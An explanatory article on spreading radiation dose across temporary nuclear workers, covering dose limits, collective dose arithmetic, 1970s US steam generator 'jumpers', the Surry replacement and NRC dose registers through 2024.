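# Spreading radiation dose across temporary workers to stay within individual limits

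## Dose limits, collective dose and the arithmetic of sharing a job

Dose spreading means putting more workers on a radioactive job so that each receives less radiation. Nuclear power plants have used it mainly for maintenance and repair close to radioactive metal, where a person can stay for only minutes or a few hours. Radiation law caps the dose that each person may receive in a year. If a job would push its crew over the cap, the plant's operator can put up shielding, use remote tools, or bring in more people. The extra people have often been temporary workers, hired for a single job or reactor shutdown. Spreading the dose can keep every worker within the limit, but the practice draws complaints because the workforce as a whole receives at least as much radiation as it would with a smaller crew, and usually somewhat more.

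### Effective dose and its limits

High doses of radiation kill enough cells to injure tissue, and they do so predictably once the dose passes a threshold. Lower doses cause no visible injury, but radiation protection assumes that they add to a person's chance of developing cancer years later. Occupational limits deal mostly with this later risk, and they use a quantity called *effective dose*, a whole-body measure of exposure weighted for health risk. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, sets out the calculation in its safety guide on occupational exposure:

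E = Σ_T w_T × (Σ_R w_R × D_T,R)

Here D_T,R is the energy that radiation of type R deposits in each kilogram of organ T. The factor w_R adjusts for the type of radiation, since alpha particles do more damage per unit of energy than gamma rays. The factor w_T adjusts for the organ's sensitivity. Adding the weighted doses across organs gives one figure for the whole body, in sieverts or, for the doses usual in a working plant, millisieverts (mSv). American records use an older unit, the rem. ORISE's *Supplementary Definitions*, a glossary for the radiation records of the US Department of Energy, defines the rem as 0.01 sievert, so 1 rem is 10 mSv. The weights are averages for a standard reference person, so two workers with the same recorded dose may well face different risks.

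The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of specialists, has no legal power, but virtually all national regulations build on its recommendations, and most countries take their dose limits from it. Its current general recommendations are in Publication 103, from 2007. According to ICRPaedia's *Dose limits*, a worker may receive an average of 20 mSv a year over five years, or 100 mSv in total, with no more than 50 mSv in any single year. The limit for a member of the public is 1 mSv a year. The IAEA standards contain the same figures for workers, and *Fukushima Nuclear Power Station* (Ono, 2012) describes the same ordinary limit for workers in Japan.

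US limits are looser. eCFR's *Occupational dose limits for adults*, the online text of the federal regulation as of July 2026, sets the limit at 5 rem (50 mSv) a year. The regulation has no five-year average, so an American worker could lawfully receive 250 mSv over five years, two and a half times the international limit.

In both systems the dose allowance applies to the person, not the job. The eCFR text requires an American plant to deduct from a worker's annual allowance any dose already received under other employers. This rule matters a great deal for people who move from site to site, and how well it protects them depends on the accuracy of their dose records. All these limits apply only to planned work. Emergencies have higher limits, which are discussed with the Fukushima accident.

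### Collective dose and the linear model

*Collective dose* is the sum of the doses of everyone exposed by a job, a plant or an industry, measured in person-sieverts or person-rem. Ten workers who receive 5 mSv each have a collective dose of 50 person-mSv, and so do fifty workers who receive 1 mSv each.

The sum of different people's doses, or collective dose, is meaningful for health only if risk rises in proportion to dose, even at the lowest doses. Under this assumption, called the *linear no-threshold model* (LNT), each extra millisievert adds the same small cancer risk, whether it is a person's first or fiftieth, and no dose is free of risk. ICRP states explicitly that collective dose rests on this assumption. It puts the combined harm from cancer and heritable disease at around 5% per sievert. At that rate, a worker who receives 20 mSv takes on an added risk of about 0.1%. If ten workers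 receive 2 mSv each instead, each takes on about 0.01%, and their risks still add up to about 0.1%.

Under the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, dividing a fixed dose among more people spreads the risk without reducing the total. If LNT is wrong at low doses, this conclusion changes. A later section covers the evidence.

Although ICRP accepts LNT for protection purposes, it recommends collective dose mainly for comparing ways of doing a job, especially when the exposed people are workers. It warns against using collective dose to forecast cancer deaths, particularly by multiplying trivial doses by very large populations. It also cites a rule of thumb from an American advisory council that if the collective dose is smaller than one divided by the risk per sievert, the most likely number of extra health effects is zero. At a risk of 5% per sievert, the cutoff is 20 person-sieverts, far more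 than the collective dose from the single repair job in the example below. A collective dose of 1 person-sievert is therefore a poor basis for predicting that somebody will fall ill, though it is still a good basis for preferring a plan that would halve the dose.

### Which principle concerns the total

Radiation protection has three general principles, and Publication 103 assigns each to either the source of radiation or the person exposed to it.

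*Justification* means that a decision to expose people must do more good than harm. It covers the whole activity, including the dose to the workforce, but is mostly used to decide whether to do the activity at all. In its guide for workplaces, the IAEA assumes that someone has already made that decision.

*Optimisation* means keeping the likelihood of exposure, the number of people exposed and the size of their individual doses as low as reasonably achievable, given economic and social factors. The principle is commonly known by the initials ALARA, and it governs the total dose once a job is going ahead. ICRP calls collective dose a key parameter for optimising the protection of workers, and the ORISE definition of ALARA covers both individual and collective exposure. A later section covers the rule's history in American regulation and the proposal to drop it.

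*Dose limits* cap the total dose each person may receive from all regulated sources, but not the number of people who may receive it.

Spreading dose across more workers lowers individual doses but increases the number of people exposed. The optimisation principle calls for both to be low and doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other. The IAEA concedes that balancing collective and individual doses may be difficult, and suggests that planners present the collective dose alongside the distribution of individual doses when they compare options.

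Optimisation has no numerical limit. ICRP says that the best option need not be the one with the lowest dose, and that no one can fix in advance a level at which efforts to reduce dose should stop. This is reasonable because shielding costs money and takes workers time to install, but it makes optimisation harder to enforce than individual dose limits. An inspector can quickly check a worker's record against 20 or 50 mSv, but to show that a collective dose was too high, the inspector has to argue that a better plan was reasonably available.

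A planner who cared only about the total dose would make the opposite mistake, using as few people as possible and letting each take a very large dose. In its 1990 recommendations, ICRP introduced the *dose constraint*, a ceiling that planners set below the legal limit for an individual's dose from one particular source. Its stated purpose is to stop optimisation from exposing some individuals far more than others. Operators may also set their own ceilings below the legal limit, and US Department of Energy sites call theirs administrative control levels.

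### The arithmetic of spreading

A short calculation shows how any such cap affects the total dose. Suppose the work itself gives a dose D, in person-mSv, whoever does it. This useful dose is the number of hours somebody must spend at the component multiplied by the dose rate there. Suppose also that each worker may receive at most L, of which t is received while getting to the job, taking over from the last person and leaving. No work is done during this *entry overhead*, and every additional worker adds another t to the total.

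Each worker then has L − t left for useful work, and the number of workers needed is

N = D / (L − t)

If all of them work up to the cap, the collective dose is

S = N × L = D × L / (L − t)

The same total can be written as S = D + N × t, which is the dose for the work plus one entry overhead per worker. Since N is larger when L is smaller, a lower cap always means a higher total if D and t stay the same and t is not zero.

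In a hypothetical job, D = 500 person-mSv and t = 1 mSv. D could come from 50 hours of work in a field of 10 mSv an hour.

| Cap per worker | Time at the component | Workers needed | Collective dose | Share lost to entry overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mSv | up to 114 minutes | 27 | 527 person-mSv | about 5% |
| 5 mSv | 24 minutes | 125 | 625 person-mSv | 20% |
| 2 mSv | 6 minutes | 500 | 1,000 person-mSv | 50% |

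(In the first row the formula gives 26.3 workers. A plant cannot hire a third of a person, so 27 people go in and the overhead is 27 person-mSv.)

Every dose in the table is within the legal limits. In the last row, nobody receives more than a tenth of the international yearly average, so a report that listed only the highest individual dose would make this job look by far the best run of the three. But its collective dose is nearly twice that of the first job for the same repair, and workers receive half of it while walking in and out.

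Lowering the individual dose cap increases the collective dose, slightly at first and then steeply. Cutting the cap from 20 to 5 mSv adds 98 person-mSv, and cutting it from 5 to 2 mSv adds another 375. As the cap approaches 1 mSv, the number of workers needed grows without limit, because getting to the job and back uses up almost all of each worker's allowance.

Some spreading is necessary to comply with dose limits, so the practice is not wrong in itself. The plan with the lowest collective dose, 501 person-mSv, sends in one person for the entire 50 hours, and that person receives the whole dose. This is ten times the highest dose that the ordinary limits allow in any year, and well above the 100 mSv at which ICRP sees a greater likelihood of direct tissue injury and a significant risk of cancer. Using a crew of 27 instead adds only 26 person-mSv to the collective dose, which seems well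 worth accepting.

The lower caps are harder to judge. On the 5% figure, lowering the cap from 20 mSv to 2 mSv cuts the added risk to the most exposed worker from 0.1% to 0.01%. But under LNT, the expected harm to the whole group rises from about 0.026 to 0.05 cases, and 473 more people bear some of the risk. Arithmetic can't settle which choice is fairer. Someone who thinks that no individual should bear a conspicuous share of a plant's risk could reasonably choose the larger crew, while someone who wants the least expected harm would choose the smaller one.

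The formula treats D as fixed, but a person who does a job once, for six minutes, is probably slower than one who has two hours to get used to it. If the larger crew needed a fifth more time at the component, D would be 600 person-mSv and the last row would change to 600 workers and 1,200 person-mSv. Rehearsal outside the radiation area reduces this extra time. The overhead, t, also differs from job to job. It is small for a worker who waits behind shielding and has a short walk, and large for one who has to climb through a hot area to reach the work. Where t is close to zero, spreading the work leaves the total dose almost unchanged.

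Changing D is the better remedy where possible. Suppose shielding halves the dose rate at the component in the example but leaves the dose rate on the route in unchanged. With a cap of 5 mSv, the job now takes 63 workers instead of 125, and the collective dose falls from 625 to 313 person-mSv, before counting the dose to whoever installs the shielding. The IAEA standards accordingly rank engineered controls first, administrative controls second and personal protective equipment last. Moving people through a high-dose area in turn, which the guide calls job rotation, is an administrative control. Under the guide, an operator may consider job rotation when no other practicable means of control is available, should use as little of it as possible, and may not substitute it for proper control of exposure.

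### Why outages call for hired labour

During an outage, the operator shuts the reactor down to refuel, inspect and repair it. Much of a plant's highest-dose work happens then, because workers can reach equipment that is too dangerous to approach or impossible to open while the reactor is running, and that equipment stays radioactive after shutdown. The IAEA names planned maintenance at nuclear plants and some uranium mining as work that might need the flexibility of a five-year average. In most other settings, it considers a yearly dose above 20 mSv unusual if the operator has optimised protection properly.

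An idle plant earns nothing, so the operator has a strong reason to finish quickly and to run many jobs at once. This takes extra workers, but only for weeks, so a permanent staff is poorly suited to it. In the example, with a cap of 5 mSv, the job takes 125 people doing 24 minutes of useful work each, and the operator would have little reason to employ them all year for that.

Dose limits make the mismatch worse. Under the international limit, a permanent fitter who receives 20 mSv in one outage has used up the average annual allowance, and one who receives 50 mSv has only 50 left for the following four years. The plant will want that fitter again, perhaps for work that only a few people know how to do. A newcomer arrives with an allowance that the plant has not yet used. Hired workers therefore provide both labour and unused dose allowance, most easily when the task can be taught quickly.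 Difficult welding is harder to spread across new workers, because the plant may run out of qualified welders long before it runs out of willing recruits.

Many of these people are contract workers, employed by a contractor or subcontractor rather than the plant's operator, though some contract workers have permanent jobs. ICRP treats temporary staff like any other workers, with the same dose limits, and expects their employer and the holder of the plant's licence to cooperate in protecting them. An operator may be able to move its own fitter to a job away from radiation when the fitter nears the limit, but a person hired for the outage who receives the same dose may have no other job to go to. IAEA asks regulators to ensure that workers near a limit do not lose their right to work, and asks managers to plan so that nobody uses up a large part of their dose limit in a short time. Hiring people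 to work for a few minutes in a very strong radiation field is hard to reconcile with that second request.

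## Steam generator repairs in the United States, 1969 to 1984

In a pressurised-water reactor, the more common of the two main American designs, the water that cools the core stays liquid under high pressure and flows through a *steam generator*, a tall steel vessel packed with thousands of thin tubes, each bent into an upside-down U. The hot water enters a bowl at the bottom of the vessel, called the channel head, climbs through the tubes and comes back down. On the way it boils a separate supply of water outside the tubes, and the steam drives the turbine. The tube walls have to be thin enough to let heat through, but they also have to keep radioactive water out of the steam.

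At several plants in the 1970s, steam generator tubes corroded and began to leak. *Radiological Assessment of Steam Generator Removal and Replacement* (Hoenes, Mueller and McCormack, 1980), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reports that operators had to keep shutting reactors down to inspect the tubes and plug the bad ones. Because a plugged tube carries no heat, a plant with many plugs also produced less power while it was running.

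The radiation around the tubes was also getting stronger. Corrosion sheds metal particles into the cooling water, the particles become radioactive as they pass through the core, and some settle on the inside of pipes and tubes. *Occupational Exposure and ALARA*, a paper from about 1979 by Hinson and Murphy of the NRC staff, lists these rising radiation fields among the main causes of higher doses, along with routine maintenance and a run of unexpected repairs to large components. A plant that plugged tubes every year was therefore likely to send workers into a stronger field each time.

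### Jumpers

Workers plugged the tubes at their open ends, which they could reach only from the channel head. The people who climbed in were known as jumpers, or glow-boys. Christy (1984), in *Nuclear Janitors Risk Health and Safety*, reports that most were men in their mid-twenties, and that they could stay inside for only a few minutes before reaching their permitted dose. Reactor manufacturers hired some directly, and specialist contractors hired others. Some were construction workers between jobs. A spokesman for one contractor said that it had employed everyone from college professors to bartenders, and that good pay attracted them, but Christy writes that most had few skills and poor prospects elsewhere.

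The jumpers had no union, health insurance or job security. An official of the main electrical workers' union told Christy that they were very hard to organise because they were scattered across the country and small contractors hired them once or twice a year. One contractor's training film compared the radiation they would receive with eating charcoal-broiled steak or smoking cigarettes. A factory worker who had taken the job during a slack period said he knew it was a risk, but thought it would be all right because he would not do it again. This was sensible reasoning about his own dose, but it did not reduce the collective dose, because the plant would need somebody else for the next jump.

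### Three rem a quarter

American law then limited a worker's dose to 1.25 rem per calendar quarter in ordinary cases. An employer could go up to 3 rem (30 mSv) a quarter if it had the worker's dose history on file and the worker's lifetime total stayed within 5 rem for each year of age past 18. There was no separate annual limit. A 25-year-old newcomer had a lifetime allowance of 35 rem, so most jumpers would reach the quarterly limit first. Christy gives the permitted dose as 5 to 12 rem a year, which is four times the two quarterly limits.

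Suppose the dose rate in a channel head is 20 rem an hour. A worker reaches the quarterly limit of 3 rem in nine minutes, including the time spent climbing in and out. A job that takes three hours inside exposes workers to a combined dose of at least 60 person-rem, so the plant needs at least 20 people to do it legally in one quarter.

Each worker's dose count returned to zero on the first day of the next quarter. A jumper who received 3 rem on 31 March could receive another 3 rem on 1 April, for a two-day total higher than the amount an American worker may now receive in a year. If a repair ran past the end of a quarter, the plant could use two allowances per worker. A plant that had used up its workers' allowances could wait for the new quarter or hire new people, but waiting was expensive if the reactor was idle.

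The NRC's staff wanted to close most of this gap. Hinson and Murphy describe a proposal to add an annual limit of 5 rem while keeping the quarterly limit of 3 rem. Under that rule, the same jumper could have received only 2 rem in April and nothing more until the following January.

### The growth of the total

Plants could obey these limits while the industry's collective dose climbed steeply. *Analysis of NRC Data on Nuclear Power Plant Worker Exposures to Radiation* (Millar and Alvarez, 1981), a paper from the Environmental Policy Institute, an advocacy group in Washington, reports that American nuclear power workers received 1,247 person-rem in 1969, 39,759 in 1979 and 53,797 (about 538 person-sieverts) in 1980. A preliminary NRC count for 1981 was 54,555 person-rem. Millar and Alvarez wrote that the average individual dose had fallen over the same period.

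The totals are sound. Brooks (1981) gives the same figures for 1969 and 1979 in the NRC's annual compilation, *Occupational Radiation Exposure at Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors 1979*. Four years later, in *Occupational Radiation Exposure at Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors 1983*, Brooks revised the totals for 1979 to 1981 by less than 1%. The table uses the revised figures.

| Year | Reactors | Collective dose (person-rem) | Workers with a measurable dose | Average dose per worker (rem) | Person-rem per reactor | Workers per reactor |
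|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 7 | 1,247 | 744 (five reactors only) | 0.89 | 178 | 149 |
| 1973 | 24 | 13,963 | 14,780 | 0.94 | 582 | 616 |
| 1976 | 53 | 26,433 | 35,447 | 0.75 | 499 | 669 |
| 1979 | 67 | 39,981 | 64,122 | 0.62 | 597 | 956 |
| 1980 | 68 | 53,796 | 80,331 | 0.67 | 791 | 1,181 |
| 1981 | 70 | 54,142 | 82,183 | 0.66 | 773 | 1,174 |
| 1983 | 75 | 56,471 | 85,646 | 0.66 | 753 | 1,142 |

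The averages in Millar and Alvarez's paper are less reliable. The paper says that the average worker's dose fell from 1.03 rem in 1969 to 0.73 rem in 1979, while the number of workers at a typical plant rose from 145 to 1,010. Brooks's tables show that all four numbers cover only boiling-water reactors, although the paper lists them alongside industry-wide totals. For all reactors, the average dose fell from 0.89 to 0.62 rem and the workforce per reactor rose from 149 to 956. Elsewhere the paper gives the 1979 average as 0.68 rem, which matches neither set. It also puts the dose per reactor at under 100 person-rem in 1969 and nearly 600 in 1980, while the NRC's figures are 178 and 791.

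Another comparison, of 744 workers in 1969 with 64,073 in 1979, exaggerates the growth because only five of the seven reactors reported a worker count for 1969. If workers at the other two received the same average dose as those at the five, the 1969 total was about 1,400, and the workforce grew about 46-fold rather than 86-fold.

The NRC's figures have flaws too. Until 1980 its staff estimated collective dose by assuming that everyone in a dose band had received the midpoint dose, which may have made the totals about 10% too high. They also counted a person who worked at three plants as three people, each with a small dose. Correcting for this raises the 1979 average dose from 0.62 to 0.65 rem.

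Dose grew mostly because the industry grew. The number of reactors rose almost tenfold between 1969 and 1979, the new ones were much larger, and electricity output rose 23-fold. Workers received 1.0 person-rem for each megawatt-year of electricity in 1969 and 1.3 in 1979. As Millar and Alvarez correctly say, dose grew faster than electricity output over the decade, but the dose per megawatt-year did not rise steadily. It reached 1.9 in both 1970 and 1973, stayed between 1.0 and 1.3 from 1974 to 1979, and then rose to 1.8 in 1980.

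The better evidence of dose spreading comes from comparing 1973 with 1979. The average collective dose per reactor was almost the same in both years, at 582 and 597 person-rem, but 55% more workers per reactor shared it in 1979. Plants reported 257 workers above 5 rem in 1973 and 130 in 1979, although the national collective dose nearly tripled. Correctly counting workers who moved between plants would add about 30 to the 1979 figure, which would still be far below the 1973 figure. Brooks suggests that plants may have been preparing for the proposed 5 rem annual limit. The national figures are what we would expect if operators were managing individual doses without reducing the total, but they can't show how much of the change came from deliberate spreading, because newer and larger plants may have needed more workers anyway.

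Steam generator work accounted for only part of the high totals. The 26 boiling-water reactors, which make steam in the reactor itself and have no steam generator tubes to plug, accounted for 55% of the industry's collective dose in 1980. Hinson and Murphy mention cracked pipes and nozzles as the large unexpected repairs at these reactors. Steam generator work does explain many of the highest-dose years at pressurised-water reactors. Millar and Alvarez report that the collective dose at San Onofre in California rose from about 150 person-rem in 1979 to 2,400 in 1980, when its operator was putting sleeves inside damaged tubes to strengthen them. A welding technique that had worked in the laboratory did not always work in the plant. According to Brooks, the pressurised-water plants with high doses in the years up to 1983 had generally been doing extensive sleeving.

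### Replacing the steam generators at Surry

Instead of continuing to plug tubes, a plant could replace its steam generators. The Virginia Electric and Power Company did this first, at its Surry power station, where each of the two reactors had three steam generators. According to the NRC's safety evaluation, the company planned to replace all three at Unit 2 between January and June 1979 while Unit 1 kept running, then start on Unit 1 in October that year. The work on Unit 1 slipped by about a year, and crews were still cutting out its old steam generators in the last weeks of 1980.

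Crews replaced the lower part of each steam generator, which holds the tubes, in three stages. They prepared the area after shutdown, cut the reactor's cooling pipes and removed the old part, and then welded in a new one. Hoenes and colleagues found that the highest doses came from work close to the cooling pipes and the channel head, such as cutting, welding and removing supports. For each steam generator, they estimated 270 to 310 person-rem for preparation, 290 to 420 for removal and 240 to 830 for installation, or 800 to 1,560 in all.

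The steam generator replacement at Surry resulted in a lower dose than Hoenes and colleagues had estimated, which is not surprising because they had deliberately aimed for an upper bound. Millar and Alvarez put the dose at 2,020 person-rem, about 670 for each steam generator, "despite elaborate dose-reduction techniques". (They describe this as the dose for both reactors in 1978 and 1979, but only Unit 2's steam generators were replaced in that period.)

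The job took hundreds of workers because of the limits on individual dose. At 3 rem a quarter, one worker could lawfully receive 6 rem over the planned six months, so a total of 2,020 person-rem required at least 337 people, even if everyone reached the limit in both quarters. If the company kept the average to 2 rem per person, it needed 1,010 people.

Many people on the site were new to radiation work, and some were worried enough to complain. An NRC inspection record from March 1979 describes discussion sessions that the company had agreed to hold for its contract workers, 20 to 25 at a time. The sessions seem to have started only after the complaints. The inspectors sat in on one that lasted two and a half hours and dealt mainly with concerns that workers had already taken to the company and the NRC. Those attending received a handout on dose limits, ALARA and ways to send in comments.

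Hoenes and colleagues concluded from Surry that managing the number of people was one of the main problems. They recommended that future crews practise on full-size models, that supervisors brief workers before each task and question them afterwards, and that newcomers to radiation zones get special attention. They also advised leaving water in the outer part of the steam generator for as long as possible to shield people working nearby. Their report included a section on limiting the dose to observers. A first-of-its-kind repair attracts visitors, who add to the collective dose.

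Hoenes and colleagues argue that replacing a steam generator saves more dose than it adds, because the new one lowers the radiation field and removes the need for constant inspection and plugging. Surry's record makes this plausible. Workers at its two reactors received 12,542 person-rem between 1975 and 1979, more than twice as much as at any other pressurised-water site in Brooks's five-year list. Leaving out the replacement, that is about 2,100 person-rem a year, so replacing three steam generators added roughly one more year of Surry's usual dose. If the replacement then saved 400 person-rem a year, it would offset that dose in about five years, although most of the people spared would not be those who had done the work.

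The alternatives to replacing whole steam generators were not obviously better. Hoenes and colleagues estimated that replacing the tubes inside an existing generator would give workers a collective dose of about 2,300 person-rem, more than Surry's crews received for replacing three whole generators. Plugging tubes gave a smaller dose each time, but it had to be repeated for as long as the corrosion continued.

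### A total without a limit

Millar and Alvarez concluded from Surry that the utilities saw no foreseeable limit on the collective dose to workers. They pointed out that neither the NRC nor any other agency regulated this total, whereas the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did limit what a plant could release into its surroundings. Utilities had only to follow ALARA, and the NRC had not decided how much money they should spend on doing so. Millar and Alvarez thought a shortage of some skilled craftsmen might be the first thing to stop the total from rising. According to Christy, the EPA had similarly criticised the industry for distributing exposure more widely instead of reducing it.

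The NRC knew about the problem. Hinson and Murphy report that its staff had considered annual collective dose goals for each type of plant, but preferred to require every licensee to run an ALARA programme that inspectors could check. The preface to Brooks's volume for 1983 still lists one use of the data as deciding whether the workforce needed a collective dose limit, and mentions methods of reducing individual doses "that may increase the collective dose". By then the annual total had been above 50,000 person-rem for four years. It has since fallen by more than 90%, for reasons covered in a later section, to 4,903 person-rem in 2024, according to the NRC's *Occupational Radiation Exposure at Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors and Other Facilities 2024*.

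The likely harm from these doses was much disputed. Millar and Alvarez applied published risk estimates to 50,000 person-rem, about one year's dose, and got results ranging from 2 to 350 deaths. The ICRP's present figure of 5% per sievert gives about 27 cases of cancer or heritable disease for the total dose in 1980. ICRP discourages such forecasts, but the 1980 dose is far above 20 person-sieverts, the level below which the most likely number of extra cases is zero.

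### Clark University and the count of temporary workers

Researchers at Clark University in Massachusetts tried to find out how much of the collective dose went to temporary workers. According to Christy, they found that the number of temporary workers at American nuclear plants rose from about 2,000 in 1972 to 23,000 in 1976, and their share of the dose rose from 24% to 47%.

The share of radiation going to these workers doubled, but Christy mistakenly writes that the amount did. If the Clark percentages apply to the NRC's totals, temporary workers received about 1,600 person-rem in 1972 and 12,400 in 1976, nearly eight times as much. Many of the 23,000 temporary workers probably never entered a steam generator, although Christy treats them all as jumpers.

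The Clark centre for technology, environment and development published Mary Melville's analysis of the issue in 1981. Charles Meinhold, in *The Temporary Worker in the Nuclear Power Industry*, a review named after the monograph itself, lists her six recommendations:

- lower dose limits for temporary workers
- a sliding quarter
- stronger encouragement to the industry to follow ALARA
- better record-keeping by the NRC
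- health insurance for temporary workers
- proper information and training

Meinhold disliked nearly everything about it. He was head of safety at Brookhaven National Laboratory, a past president of the Health Physics Society and a member of ICRP's main commission. He complained that Melville relied on newspapers and unpublished work, ignored the most recent five years of evidence, wrongly claimed that there were no special standards for women, and never defined the "equity analysis" in her subtitle. He also thought she hadn't made a strong case for her first two recommendations and that the other four were unoriginal.

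He is too hard on the sliding quarter, which would count a worker's dose over any three consecutive months, so nobody could receive 3 rem on 31 March and another 3 rem the next day. That loophole existed, and closing it would have required little more than some bookkeeping. The advice can be good even if it is unoriginal, and three years later Christy was still describing jumpers without health insurance or proper training.

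If the dose limit for temporary workers had been halved, a plant would probably have hired more than twice as many jumpers because of the entry overhead. Each jumper would have received less dose, but the industry's total dose would have risen unless operators responded to the extra expense by buying shielding or machines instead.

Meinhold's most specific objection was to Melville's count. He wrote that Melville, using a method she had not yet published, found 18 times as many temporary workers in 1976 as the NRC's figure for "transient workers". The two terms mean different things. A transient worker had to start and finish work at two or more licensed facilities within a single quarter, so someone whom a contractor hired for one outage at one plant, and who then returned to a job outside the industry, was temporary but not transient. Brooks records 1,257 transient workers in 1976, and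 18 times that is 22,626, so Melville's count is almost certainly the Clark figure of 23,000.

Meinhold reasonably asked for the method behind Melville's figure of 23,000. The figure remains uncertain without it, but is not absurd. Plants reported to the NRC whenever a monitored person's employment or assignment ended, and Brooks counts 22,627 such people in 1975 and 30,548 in 1977. Nearly half of the reports covered less than 90 days. This suggests over 10,000 short-term workers a year, perhaps fewer than Melville's figure but many times the number of transients. The NRC was listing temporary workers separately by its report for 1983.

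## Dose registers that follow a worker from plant to plant

A worker who receives 2 rem at each of three American plants in one year receives 6 rem in total, over the annual limit of 5 rem. If each plant checks only the dose it gave, the excess goes unnoticed, and the limit fails to protect the workers who move around most. A *dose register* is meant to prevent this by adding up each person's doses across all employers and sites.

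### Early American records

In the 1970s, American plants sent two kinds of dose report to the NRC. One was a yearly count of the people in each dose range, without names. The other identified each monitored person whose job at the plant had ended and gave their dose. Staff coded these termination reports by hand into a computer system at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Brooks reports that by the end of 1979 the system held some 400,000 records on about 120,000 people who had left jobs at nuclear plants, which the NRC could search by name or social security number.

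This made it possible to count each transient worker only once. Brooks searched for people who started and finished jobs at two or more reactor facilities in the same calendar year, and found about 3,200 a year from 1977 to 1979. Up to nine facilities reported the same person, so the yearly counts showed these 3,200 workers as about 8,000. Their true average dose in 1979 was 1.05 rem, twice what the yearly counts implied and above the reported average of 0.62 rem for the whole workforce. The number rose to about 3,900 in 1980, according to the NRC's *Occupational radiation exposure at commercial nuclear power reactors, 1980. Annual report*.

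Brooks also looked for workers who had exceeded the quarterly limit of 3 rem by changing plants. About 1,500 workers a year moved between licensees within a single quarter, some working for as many as five. Only one appeared to have gone over the limit, and only slightly. The result is reassuring but limited, because the search could not cover anyone whose second job ran past the end of the quarter, or any dose from a workplace that did not report to the NRC.

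The search could also only discover a breach, not prevent it, because a plant sent the NRC its termination report after the worker had left. Before a job, according to Christy, jumpers alone were responsible for reporting their past exposure. They had a good reason to understate it, since a jumper who admitted to 2.5 rem could be paid to take only another half a rem until the next quarter.

### The system that utilities would not fund

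In 1982 the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's trade association, studied a shared computer system for tracking these workers. Christy reports that it would have cost about $150,000 and that five utilities could have run it. The Forum expected the system to stop jumpers from working past their limits and to help researchers study the long-term effects of low doses.

A survey of all American utilities found too few willing to take part. Thirteen, about a third, would not commit any money. These figures imply about 39 utilities, so an equal share of the system's $150,000 cost would have been less than $4,000 each. Split among only the 26 that had not refused, it would have been less than $6,000 each. Christy does not say whether the $150,000 was a single payment or a yearly cost, but either way the utilities seem likely to have been able to afford it.

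Christy doesn't give their reasons. They could have pointed out that the NRC had found only one possible breach, but its search had such large gaps that this was weak evidence against needing a better system. They may also have seen little benefit in a system that would sometimes exclude a willing worker during an outage.

### How the present register joins records

The NRC's register, the Radiation Exposure Information and Reporting System, grew out of the Oak Ridge file. Its most important change came in 1994, when new rules replaced the anonymous yearly counts and termination reports with an annual dose report for every monitored person. Each record includes an identification number and the number's type. The NRC treats records with the same number and type as one person's, and adds up the doses in them for the year.

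Licensees reported 133,240 monitored individuals for 2024, but after removing the double counting of people who move between plants, the NRC found 90,579 people. Of these, 22,509 had been monitored by at least two licensees.

The NRC's register is good for checking whether the system worked last year, but its data arrive too late to screen workers before they start a job. Plants have until 30 April to report the previous year's doses. If the worker with three jobs did them in February, May and September, the NRC might not see the 6 rem until the following spring. Workers can request their own records from the register, but a plant that wants to know in September what dose a newcomer has received since January has to find out from the worker, earlier employers or some other source.

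### Transient workers in 2024

The NRC's report on 2024 compares doses before and after joining the records. The table gives its figures for light-water reactors, which include both main American designs.

| | Transients, plant by plant | Transients, records joined | All workers, plant by plant | All workers, records joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People monitored | 62,470 | 21,689 | 122,389 | 81,608 |
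| People with a measurable dose | 31,780 | 15,418 | 52,082 | 35,720 |
| Collective dose (person-rem) | 3,157 | 3,157 | 4,903 | 4,903 |
| Average measurable dose (rem) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| People at 1–2 rem | 60 | 311 | 106 | 357 |
| People at 2–3 rem | 3 | 13 | 7 | 17 |
| People above 3 rem | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The NRC calculates the last column by removing duplicates from the plants' combined count of 52,082. Transient workers with a measurable dose appeared 31,780 times in that count but numbered only 15,418, so 16,362 entries were duplicates. Subtracting these leaves 35,720.

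With each plant's records counted separately, transient workers average 0.10 rem, while the 20,302 workers who stayed at one facility average about 0.09 rem. Combining each worker's records across plants doubles the transients' average to 0.20 rem (2 mSv) and leaves the others' unchanged. Transients were 43% of the reactor workers with a measurable dose, and they received 64% of the collective dose.

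The effect is stronger at the highest doses. Separate plant reports contain 113 doses above 1 rem, but 374 people received more than 1 rem in total, and 324 of them were transients. Most of the 374 have no dose above 1 rem in the separate reports, because no single plant had given them that much.

These doses are still far below the limit. Across all the licensees in the NRC's report, including those outside nuclear power, joining the records raised the number of transients between 2 and 3 rem from 5 to 16. Two more received between 3 and 4 rem. The highest dose for any worker was 4.45 rem, and nobody exceeded 5. (The NRC's text says that the correction raised the average for transients by 45%. Its own figures of 0.10 and 0.21 rem show that the average doubled. The 45% fits the rise for all workers, from 0.11 to 0.16 rem.)

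The NRC lists seven doses above 5 rem between 2014 and 2024: two each in 2015, 2017 and 2020, and one in 2018. The list does not show whether any of those people exceeded the limit by working more than one job.

Transients received 64% of the industry's total dose in 2024, up from about 8% in 1979, when 3,200 transients received roughly 3,400 person-rem. Some of the increase must come from a wider definition, since Brooks counted only people who both started and finished at least two jobs within the year, while the NRC now counts anyone with dose records from two facilities. The average doses also need careful interpretation, because the register does not show whether a worker who travels from outage to outage is a specialist whom many plants want or a newcomer hired for an unused allowance.

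### Doses that the register misses

The finding that nobody exceeded 5 rem applies only to the records that the NRC linked. Its analysis leaves out two large groups of workplaces. The first is facilities licensed by Agreement States, which have taken over from the NRC the regulation of many users of radioactive material. Commercial power reactors in every state report to the NRC, but an industrial radiography firm in an Agreement State doesn't have to. Some of these facilities report voluntarily, but the NRC excludes them from this analysis.

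This gap matters because radiographers, who use gamma rays to inspect welds, receive some of the highest doses. Radiography firms reported all 25 people who received more than 3 rem in 2024. Agreement States license more than eight times as many facilities as the NRC in the affected categories, which also include makers and distributors of radioactive material. A person could receive 3 rem at a firm licensed by an Agreement State and another 3 rem at a reactor, and the NRC's analysis would include only the reactor dose.

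The NRC's check also omits Department of Energy sites. The department collects and publishes its own workers' doses separately, so the check does not detect a contractor who exceeds 5 rem by working at both a weapons site and a power plant. In both cases the plant must still deduct earlier doses, but nobody in the NRC's system adds up the figures afterwards.

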